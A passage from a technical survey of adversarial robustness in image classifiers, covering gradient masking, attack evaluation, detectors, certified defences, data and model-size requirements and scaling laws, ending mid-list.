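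Results from the 2026 competition support the same conclusion. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, that searches for adversarial examples using only PGD. On small fully connected classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it found 126 adversarial examples, while the best verifiers found 127. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of downsized photographs, it found 35 and the best verifier found 39. The verifiers left some cases undecided, and these may contain undiscovered adversarial examples, so PGD may have missed somewhat more than these counts suggest.

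Another test in the competition used networks of 1.7 million parameters that were designed to hide adversarial examples from PGD. SuperSimple found adversarial examples in none of the 60 cases, while α,β-CROWN found them in 45. PGD is a good approximation on many ordinary small networks, but it can fail completely on a network of the same size with misleading gradients. Nobody can run the exact comparison on a large ImageNet classifier to check whether PGD is a good approximation there.

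### Gradient masking and the 2018 re-evaluation

A defence can unintentionally produce misleading gradients. Suppose a programmer rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classification, hoping to erase small perturbations. A tiny change in a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, but a perturbation that pushes enough pixels over a rounding threshold may still cause an error.

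Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence. They distinguish three causes and give a way round each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. The attacker runs the defence normally to obtain the prediction, but uses a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can be the unrounded pixel itself.
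- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the picture or the network at random. A gradient from one random draw is unreliable, so the attacker averages over many draws.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long calculations, such as a defence that repeatedly "cleans" the picture before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient has a usable size.

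The group examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network, excluding those with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the inventors had chosen. Accuracy under attack was 0% for four of the seven, and 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, an MNIST defence, kept 55% accuracy, although the group showed that its principle offered no protection and that only imperfections in the implementation stopped the best attack. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the version from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

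The seven masked defences included tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so masking isn't peculiar to one scale. It is a greater danger for large networks because no exact method is available to expose it. Athalye and colleagues recommend looking for several warning signs instead:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
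- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- An attacker with no budget limit at all still fails on some images.

Each of these is a contradiction, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. An unlimited attacker, for instance, can replace the picture with one from another class. The group cautions that the list may miss some cases, so passing every check does not prove that a defence is robust.

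### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current figures

Inventors used to choose the attacks for testing their own defences, and AutoAttack replaces these with a standard set. One of its attacks needs no gradients, which gives some protection against gradient masking. In a large re-test, AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies that inventors had published. RobustBench uses it to rank classifiers. Because even AutoAttack may overestimate robustness, the organisers also exclude types of defence that mainly hinder gradient-based attacks, and they invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular network.

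When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest entry dated from 2024. The leading networks were:

| Pictures and budget | Networks listed | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

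All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a robust network after training.

Robustness doesn't fall steadily with scale in the table. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the same picture size and ℓ∞ budget, yet the best score is 30 points lower with 100 classes than with 10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 49 times as many values per picture, but its best score is 17 points higher than CIFAR-100's. ImageNet's budget per pixel is half that of the CIFAR datasets, and its photographs contain far more detail.

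Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the classifier still gets right under attack. This share is 80% for the CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255, 60% for CIFAR-100 and 79% for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure would fall if the attacker had the larger CIFAR-10 budget, so the similar scores don't mean that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers are about equally robust.

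Common attacks and budgets make the networks within one row comparable, but they help less in comparisons with toy models. RobustBench had no ranking for MNIST, let alone for artificial data, so toy experimenters still choose their own budgets and attacks. The certified networks are also hard to compare with those in the table. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better of the two that Ladner and colleagues list has a certified accuracy of 35.5%, about 40 points below the RobustBench leader. Part of that gap arises because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. But the certified network also classifies only 57.2% of clean images correctly, because its training made proofs easier but reduced accuracy.

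### Which class is correct after the attack

Researchers also differ over what counts as an error. In verification, a network usually counts as robust at an image if its prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation, whether or not that prediction is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would therefore count as robust on every image. Robust accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct, but for photographs it checks the prediction against the class of the original image, which assumes that the attack has not changed the true class.

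In a task like the seven-number one from Stevinson's group, where the class with the most evidence is correct, the experimenter can recompute the correct class after an attack instead of keeping the original label. Suppose the evidence for class 3 is 0.50 and the evidence for class 5 is 0.48. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower the first to 0.47 and raise the second to 0.51, which makes class 5 correct. If the experimenter keeps the original label, a network that answers "5" is scored as wrong, and a network that still answers "3" is scored as robust even though its answer is now incorrect.

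The effect on the score can be large. If the seven numbers are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the attacker can change the true class whenever the top two numbers are less than 2ε apart. A classifier that follows the rule perfectly would then have, under the original labels, a robust accuracy of

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^7 = (1-16/255)^7 \approx 64\%$$

With recomputed labels, the same classifier scores 100%. An experimenter who kept the original labels might wrongly blame the 36-point shortfall on superposition or some other flaw in the network.

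Photographs have no labelling rule that could be used to recompute the label after an attack. Athalye and colleagues define an adversarial example by the true class of the original image and assume that two pictures within a small distance look identical. Marro and Lombardi call their similar definition a simplification of human perception that is adequate when ε is small enough. It is doubtful that 8/255 is small enough for every CIFAR-10 picture, because people also misclassified many of the attacked images that fooled the network from Bartoldson's group. Even a perfect classifier may therefore score below 100% on CIFAR-10, and nobody has an exact figure for that ceiling. A toy network at 90% with recomputed labels and a CIFAR-10 network at 75% with original labels may differ by less than 15 points in how far they fall short of their ceilings.

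Robustness scores on ImageNet are also harder to interpret because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. If an attack makes a network label a German shepherd as a Doberman, RobustBench counts the error the same as if the label were "traffic light". Athalye and colleagues thought such near misses were less meaningful, so on ImageNet they picked a wrong class at random and required the attack to produce it. This is harder for the attacker, so a network can look more robust than it would under an attack that accepts any error. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few, distinct classes, they counted every wrong answer.

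## Defences that worked on small images, tested on larger ones

Many defences were first developed for classifiers of handwritten digits or tiny photographs. Adversarial training and one kind of certified defence later worked on full-sized photographs too. Others stopped working when the images changed, sometimes because they depended on details as specific as the black border around an MNIST digit.

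### Detectors that depended on MNIST

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject attacked images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, using an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. They evaded all ten when they adapted the attack to each detector. On CIFAR-10, some detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

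Hendrycks and Gimpel had built one of the ten detectors on principal component analysis, which describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Attacked MNIST digits put far more weight on the last patterns than clean digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST. The last patterns therefore consist mostly of border pixels, which an ordinary attack brightens slightly. CIFAR-10 pictures have no empty border, and clean and attacked images showed no detectable difference there. Even on MNIST, an attacker could escape detection by keeping the weights on the last patterns unchanged.

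A detector from Feinman and colleagues rejects an image if its activations in the network's last hidden layer are too far from those of training images in the predicted class. On MNIST it caught the standard attack, and evading it raised the average length of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the adversarial images fitted their wrong class better than the originals had fitted the right one. Carlini and Wagner suspected that the detector behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type already known to resist attack on MNIST, but they did not explain why it fails so completely on CIFAR-10.

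Feinman's group also proposed a detector whose relative benefit carried over from MNIST to CIFAR-10. It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Evading it took perturbations about 80% longer than fooling the undefended network on MNIST, and 95% longer on CIFAR-10. However, the perturbations that fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average length of only 0.17, about a tenth of that on MNIST, and doubling that length still gives a change that is very hard to see. On ImageNet, according to Carlini and Wagner, flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value can be enough to change the prediction.

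One defence appeared effective on MNIST only because its inventors had started from a weak network. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each digit to its main patterns before classifying it. Using 25 patterns made a small fully connected network nearly three times as hard to fool, but an undefended convolutional network was still harder to fool. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, the network became no harder to fool.

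### Thresholds and analysis by synthesis

Adversarial training produced thresholds in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The group tried to build these thresholds and the network's other peculiarities into new networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD attacks on the new networks succeeded on every test image. The thresholds may have helped the original network, but they were not enough to protect another one, even on MNIST.

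Rounding every pixel to pure black or pure white works better than applying a ReLU threshold. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained an otherwise ordinary network on rounded digits, and it kept 64% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A likely reason is that a ReLU threshold erases changes to dark pixels only, while rounding also erases changes to bright ones. Neither rounding nor thresholding helps much with photographs.

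Schott's group wanted a defence that depended less on such tricks. Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains a separate generative model for each digit, which means a network that can produce new images of that digit. Classification then works as follows:

1. The program takes the generative model for one digit and tries 8,000 random settings of its internal variables.
2. It improves the best setting with 50 steps of gradient descent, to bring the generated image as close as possible to the input.
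3. It scores the digit by how close the match is, with a penalty for unusual settings.
4. It repeats this for all ten digits and chooses the one with the best score.

An attacker who moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε can change its distance from any generated image by at most ε, which limits how much the scores can change. The group used this limit to derive a guaranteed robustness radius for each digit, averaging 0.69. The table gives accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks they tried.

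| MNIST network | Clean | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Much of the robustness in the ℓ∞ column comes from the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Rounding the pixels to black or white is enough to raise the analysis-by-synthesis model's score in that column from 8% to 77%. The adversarially trained network's robustness also did not carry over to other kinds of attack on the same digits. An attacker who could repaint 12 pixels fooled it more often than they fooled the undefended network. Mądry's group had estimated its typical ℓ2 distance to an error at more than 5, but Schott and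 colleagues found a distance of 1.4 using an attack that needs no gradients.

On CIFAR-10, analysis by synthesis reached only 54% accuracy in a preliminary experiment, even without an attack. The method picks the class that can best reproduce the picture, but most pixels in a photograph depend on background, lighting and pose, and this variation probably outweighs the differences between a cat and a dog. The computation also grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, the search would begin with eight million trial images for each photograph. When *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) moved its comparison of networks from MNIST to CIFAR-10, it replaced analysis by synthesis with a hybrid, an ordinary classifier whose training also includes a generative objective. The hybrid keeps only part of the original idea, but the generative objective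 does improve robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is unusual because its inventors reported the largest gain on the largest images. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the network to give a clean image and its attacked copy similar logits:

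$$\text{loss} = \text{adversarial training loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \lVert f(x) - f(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here f gives the logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and an attacker who had to make the model predict a chosen wrong class, it raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%.

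Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, brought the ImageNet figure down to 0.6%. They ran ordinary PGD for up to 1,000 steps, whereas Kannan's group had used at most 10 on ImageNet, compared with 40 on MNIST. Pairing had made the loss surface around each image bumpier, a mild case of gradient masking, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan's group accepted the result for the networks they had released, but replied that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% figure was therefore never re-tested directly.

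Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks on three datasets and attacked them with many more steps and random starts, up to 10,000 starts per digit on MNIST. They also tested logit squeezing, a method from Kannan's paper that penalises large logits and needs less computation. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other two datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class.

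| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Logit squeezing | 5.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Pairing, with labels taught on clean images only | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Logit squeezing fails on all three datasets, although it had scored 70.6% on MNIST under PGD with the usual settings. Pairing without full adversarial training matches adversarial training on MNIST and beats it on CIFAR-10, but gives almost no protection on Tiny ImageNet, so a researcher who tested only on the first two would have chosen the wrong method.

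Pairing did slightly better in the form that Kannan's group mainly recommended, where half the training images were clean and half attacked. It added 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Each test used only 1,000 images, so the MNIST gain is within sampling error. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that even the larger gains were real robustness. At best, a small benefit carried over, much smaller than the 24 points first reported for ImageNet.

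### What adversarial training lost on larger images

Adversarial training also improved robustness beyond MNIST, but the loss of accuracy on clean images varied with the dataset. In experiments by Mądry's group, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, where the network was also far less accurate under attack than on MNIST.

Adversarial training did so poorly on ImageNet at first that it could have seemed to work only on small images. Kannan and colleagues reported 3.9% accuracy under attack, up from a previous best of 1.5%, after training for about six days on 53 graphics processors. Current ImageNet classifiers trained with the same basic defence score above 60%. Much of that difference must come from the smaller attack budget, now usually 4/255 instead of 16/255, but the early training recipe was also weak. Kannan's group mixed clean images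 into the training and used attacks that aimed for chosen wrong classes. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that both choices depart from minimising the worst-case loss, and Mosbach's group confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that training works better when the attacks can aim for any error.

### Certified defences on larger images

Certified defences come with a proof, so a stronger attack can't undo them. On larger images, however, they can be less accurate, or their proof can cover only smaller perturbations.

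Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. The calculated ranges always contain every value the units can take, but they are often too wide. Suppose inputs a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and a third adds the two results. The third unit's output is 2a, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method gives 0.6 to 1.4 because it ignores that the first two units share their inputs. Such errors build up with depth. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the interval bound itself, so that the weights adjusted until the ranges were tight. This gave the best certified results of its time on MNIST,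 SVHN and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they obtained a useful guarantee only on downscaled images.

Randomized smoothing does reach full ImageNet, because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise of spread σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class gets a share p_A of the answers and the runner-up a share p_B, no perturbation shorter than R in ℓ2 distance can change the result:

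$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 84% and 16%, R is about 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight form of the guarantee and certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at that radius. They wrote that no other certified defence had yet proved feasible on ImageNet. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports 56% at the same radius after adversarial training of the underlying network, which combines the two defences that still worked on large photographs.

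The formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing does not include the number of pixels, which helps explain why the method scales to larger images. But when an attack changes every pixel, a fixed ℓ2 radius covers a smaller change per pixel on a larger image. A radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ attack up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only up to 0.33/255 on ImageNet. The method carried over to ImageNet, but this guarantee falls well short of the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 that most ImageNet tests use.

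### The same networks trained on digits and on objects

Most comparisons between MNIST and CIFAR-10 change the network along with the images. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) used the same architectures for both datasets. They enlarged MNIST digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images and gave them three colour channels, then trained three types of undefended network on each dataset, with 20 runs per type and matching initial weights. They measured accuracy under FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3, divided it by clean accuracy, and averaged the result over that range. A score of 1 means the attack never lowered accuracy.

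After training, ResNet-50 networks scored 0.57 on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10. LeNet, a small convolutional network, scored 0.52 and 0.10, and a fully connected network scored 0.31 and 0.03. The MNIST score was higher for all three, so architecture can't explain why MNIST classifiers are more robust.

To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the task, the group blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph at half strength and trained networks to name either the digit or the object. ResNet-50 scored 0.30 on digits and 0.08 on objects with the same kind of picture, so part of the advantage comes from the task of recognising digits. The group also concluded that the pictures matter, because digits in blends were easier to attack than plain digits. That comparison is less clean, because blending halves the digit's contrast and so doubles the size of a given perturbation relative to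 the digit.

The direction of the MNIST advantage is well supported, since Carlini and Wagner found the same with a much stronger attack, but its size is less certain. The budgets go up to almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy that dropped to random guessing at the smallest budget would still score about 0.125, and the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks scored close to that. A narrower range of budgets could therefore give a very different ratio.

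### Whether CIFAR-10 recipes hold on ImageNet

Researchers often choose a defence's settings on CIFAR-10 because each trial takes little compute, but those settings can be a poor choice for another dataset, even if the defence works on both. In experiments by Mosbach's group on CIFAR-10, training on half clean and half attacked images gave 73.8% clean accuracy and 7.3% under attack, better on both counts than training on attacked images only (65.7% and 6.7%). On Tiny ImageNet, the same mixture raised clean accuracy by five points but cut accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 9.4%, a loss of over two-fifths. The training attacks also differed between the datasets, so image size or the number of classes may not be the cause.

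By 2023 researchers were studying adversarial training on ImageNet as a separate problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), for example, examined architectures and training methods. More recent results suggest that the basic method carries over to larger datasets better than its settings do. Wang and colleagues' 2025 CLIP model shows that adversarial training still works on billions of captioned images, but it used a three-stage schedule that has no counterpart on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, a modification used in the leading RobustBench entries for both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, is a good candidate for an intervention that carries over, although the rankings do not show how many points it added to the scores.

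### What a failure on small images is worth

Small datasets are more useful for rejecting defences than for approving them. Carlini and Wagner left ImageNet out of their study because attacks are easier and defences harder on ImageNet, so a detector that had already failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was unlikely to work. Schott's group made a related argument that if nobody can build an MNIST digit classifier whose errors under attack look reasonable to people, it is too early to expect one for photographs.

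Several failures carried over, as this argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, a network that Mądry's group trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same pattern on ImageNet, where training on one-step attacks gave no protection against attacks with many steps. Logit squeezing failed at every size once the attack was strong enough. Strong attacks are also more practical on small images, since testing an ImageNet classifier with 10,000 random starts per image would take a great deal of computation.

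The argument has exceptions. A method that relies on captions or on a large pretrained network can't be tested fairly on MNIST, and a network can fail on a small dataset because it has too little training data. Small datasets are also unreliable for ranking methods that all work to some degree. Logit pairing, for example, beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but collapsed on Tiny ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner advised testing new defences on CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST, and expected that harder datasets such as ImageNet would become necessary as defences improved.

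## How much data and how large a network robustness needs

A defence can fail because the network had too few training images. Two theorems about simplified settings give formulas for what robustness requires, one for the number of training examples and the other for the number of parameters. Researchers can vary both numbers in real classifiers, so these predictions are easier to test than most claims about mechanisms.

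### Why two clouds of points can require more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples ordinary and robust classification need. Its first data model is the pair of bell-shaped clouds used earlier to calculate robust accuracy, with d inputs, spread σ and centre yμ for class y. Here μ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). One training example x with label y is then enough for ordinary classification, because a linear classifier with weights w = yx gets at most 1% of new points wrong.

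Unlike a related data model in which accuracy and robustness conflict, this one allows a classifier that does well on both clean and attacked points. The learner just needs more examples to find it. If the attacker can change every input by up to a small constant ε, the number of examples n that robust learning needs lies between two limits:

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

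The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method can achieve an expected robust accuracy much above 50%, which a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a factor of log d.

The gap comes from noise in the weights. Averaging n examples gives weights equal to μ plus noise of size σ/√n in each entry. This noise mostly cancels on a clean point, but an attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which sums the absolute values of the weights, so the noise can't cancel. When the weights are mostly noise, this loss is about 0.8εdσ/√n, while the margin is about d. The classifier withstands the attack only if n is larger than roughly ε²σ², and σ² grows like √d.

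The earlier formula for robust accuracy gives the following results for d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, with every entry of μ equal to 1 or −1:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | almost 100% | about 30% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

With 160,000 inputs and σ = 10, robust accuracy is near zero with ten examples and almost 100% with 40. Sixteen times as many inputs therefore require four times as many examples.

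Averaging is only one way to learn, so the lower limit needs a separate argument. Given n examples, the most a learner can know about a new point is that it comes from a cloud around some list of numbers z if its class is +1, and around −z if its class is −1. When n is small, every entry of z is smaller in size than ε. The attacker can then subtract z from the positive points and add it to the negative ones, which centres both clouds on zero and makes them indistinguishable to the learner. The factor log d appears because even the largest of the d entries has to be below ε. The same perturbation works against every classifier that learned from those examples, so the toy model also reproduces the transfer of attacks between networks.

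The √d in the theorem comes from letting σ grow with d, which Schmidt's group did to keep ordinary learning equally hard. If σ stayed fixed, extra input dimensions would make ordinary learning easier and leave the robust requirement at about ε²σ². The theorem therefore implies that the ratio between the robust and ordinary requirements grows with d, not that larger pictures need more training images.

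### A binary model that resembles MNIST

In the group's second data model, each of an example's d coordinates is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite templates of d signs, and each coordinate matches its class template with probability slightly above one half. As before, one example is enough for ordinary classification, but linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples to be robust.

A simple non-linear step removes the gap: the classifier first replaces every positive input value with +1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 can't push any value across zero, so this threshold restores the original point, and one example is enough for robust classification too.

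MNIST resembles this binary model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt's group replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and trained it on subsets of the digits, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, thresholds almost matched the best published robustness even without adversarial training. PGD had defeated the hand-built thresholds of Mądry's group on every image, and thresholds may have helped here because this budget is a third of the usual one. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take values across the whole range, the thresholds made no significant difference, so the binary model correctly predicted where they would help.

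### The shortage in real image sets

On some datasets, adversarially trained networks are much more robust on training images than on test images. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified almost every training image correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images, a gap of about 50 points. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to generalise. The group also trained on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, a house-number dataset with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

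These experiments support the direction of the prediction but do not test the √d rate, because they vary the number of images while d stays fixed. Testing the rate would require varying d while keeping ordinary learning equally hard, as in the data model.

The theorem's conditions also don't fit CIFAR-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates it for tasks where ordinary learning needs n₀ examples instead of one. Robust learning then needs about n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples, which is much more than n₀ only when d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. With ε below ½, as in the paper, and d = 3,072 for CIFAR-10, ordinary learning would have to succeed with far fewer than 192 images. No standard network learns CIFAR-10 well from so few.

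The 50-point gap may therefore have other causes. One may be robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how continued adversarial training can improve results on attacked training images while worsening them on attacked test images. In that case the gap depends partly on when training stops. The ImageNet experiment by Simon-Gabriel's group is another reason for caution, because their networks did better on full-size photographs than on shrunken copies, even though full-size photographs give a network far more inputs.

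### Gains from unlabelled and generated images

Carmon's group used the two-cloud model to make a more specific prediction, that the extra examples don't need labels. Their method, self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, then uses it to guess labels for the rest. If a third of the guesses are wrong, they cancel an equal number of correct ones, and the average of all the examples still points roughly along μ, at a third of its length. Enough unlabelled examples average out the noise, so robust learning needs only as many labels as ordinary learning.

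The group tested this on images by adding adversarial training to the second stage. For CIFAR-10, they selected 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method without extra data. Training on the same pictures without adversarial training gave 0% robust accuracy.

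SVHN allowed a cleaner test because its extra images already had labels, which the group could hide. At a budget of 4/255 the results were:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Hiding the labels reduced the 11-point gain by less than half a point. Robust accuracy also improved far more than clean accuracy, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 gap, because an intervention derived from the toy model then worked on real images. It does not prove that the toy mechanism is responsible. Carmon and colleagues give a simpler reason to expect the same result. A robust network has to give the same answer for all images close to a given image, and training it to do so does not require labels.

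On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the robustness gain of all 500,000. Altered copies of the labelled images, a common substitute for new data, gave essentially no gain.

Later work replaced collected pictures with generated ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson's group trained CIFAR-10 networks on up to 300 million distinct generated images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. One network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the group's best result of 73.71%.

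### Where the scaling curves level off

Bartoldson's group also measured how robustness depends on the amount of data and the size of the network. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the loss, most of which came from attacked images. For ideal generated images, statistically identical to real ones, the fit is:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

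N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Both exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as N or D grows. Halving the D term takes about 20 times as many images. With 300 million parameters and 100 million images, the N term is about 0.06, the D term about 0.14 and the constant about 0.48. Most of the remaining loss is in the constant, which neither more data nor a larger network can reduce.

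The group converted loss to accuracy using a straight line fitted to their results. On that line, a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. The same conversion gives a limit of about 84% for the best image generators they used. The 90% figure depends on the formula. A second formula the group fitted has a constant of 0.52, which would put the limit at about 87%.

To see whether the limit came from the networks or from the test, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify every other image correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The group, helped by GPT-4's answers, judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. The match between people and the fitted limit is suggestive, but it depends on three raters, on images made to fool one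 network, and on using the formula that puts the limit at 90% instead of 87%.

The group estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their own experiments used a little over 10²² operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost eight powers of ten. It also assumes that training methods do not improve.

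The scaling curves show, as Schmidt's group argued, that more data makes networks more robust. They also show that network size matters about as much as data on CIFAR-10, whereas a linear classifier is large enough for the two-cloud model. Robust accuracy can approach 100% in that model, but it seems to have a lower ceiling on CIFAR-10.

### The law of robustness

The second theorem concerns size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the most that a network's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input. A small constant means a smooth function. For a network with p parameters that fits n examples with d inputs each, they prove that

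$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{g}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The noise level ν² is the label variance that the inputs can't explain, and g is how far the network's average squared training error is below ν². A network needs about nd parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant from growing with n and d, whereas n are normally enough just to fit the data.

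The proof starts with a single smooth function f, fixed in advance, and n random labels of +1 or −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it rarely matches random labels. The probability that it matches all of them is at most about exp(−nd/Lip(f)²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/Lip(f)². Rearranging gives the bound that Lip(f) is at least about √(nd/p).

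The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, and the network fits some of it. Stopping training before that point avoids the conclusion.
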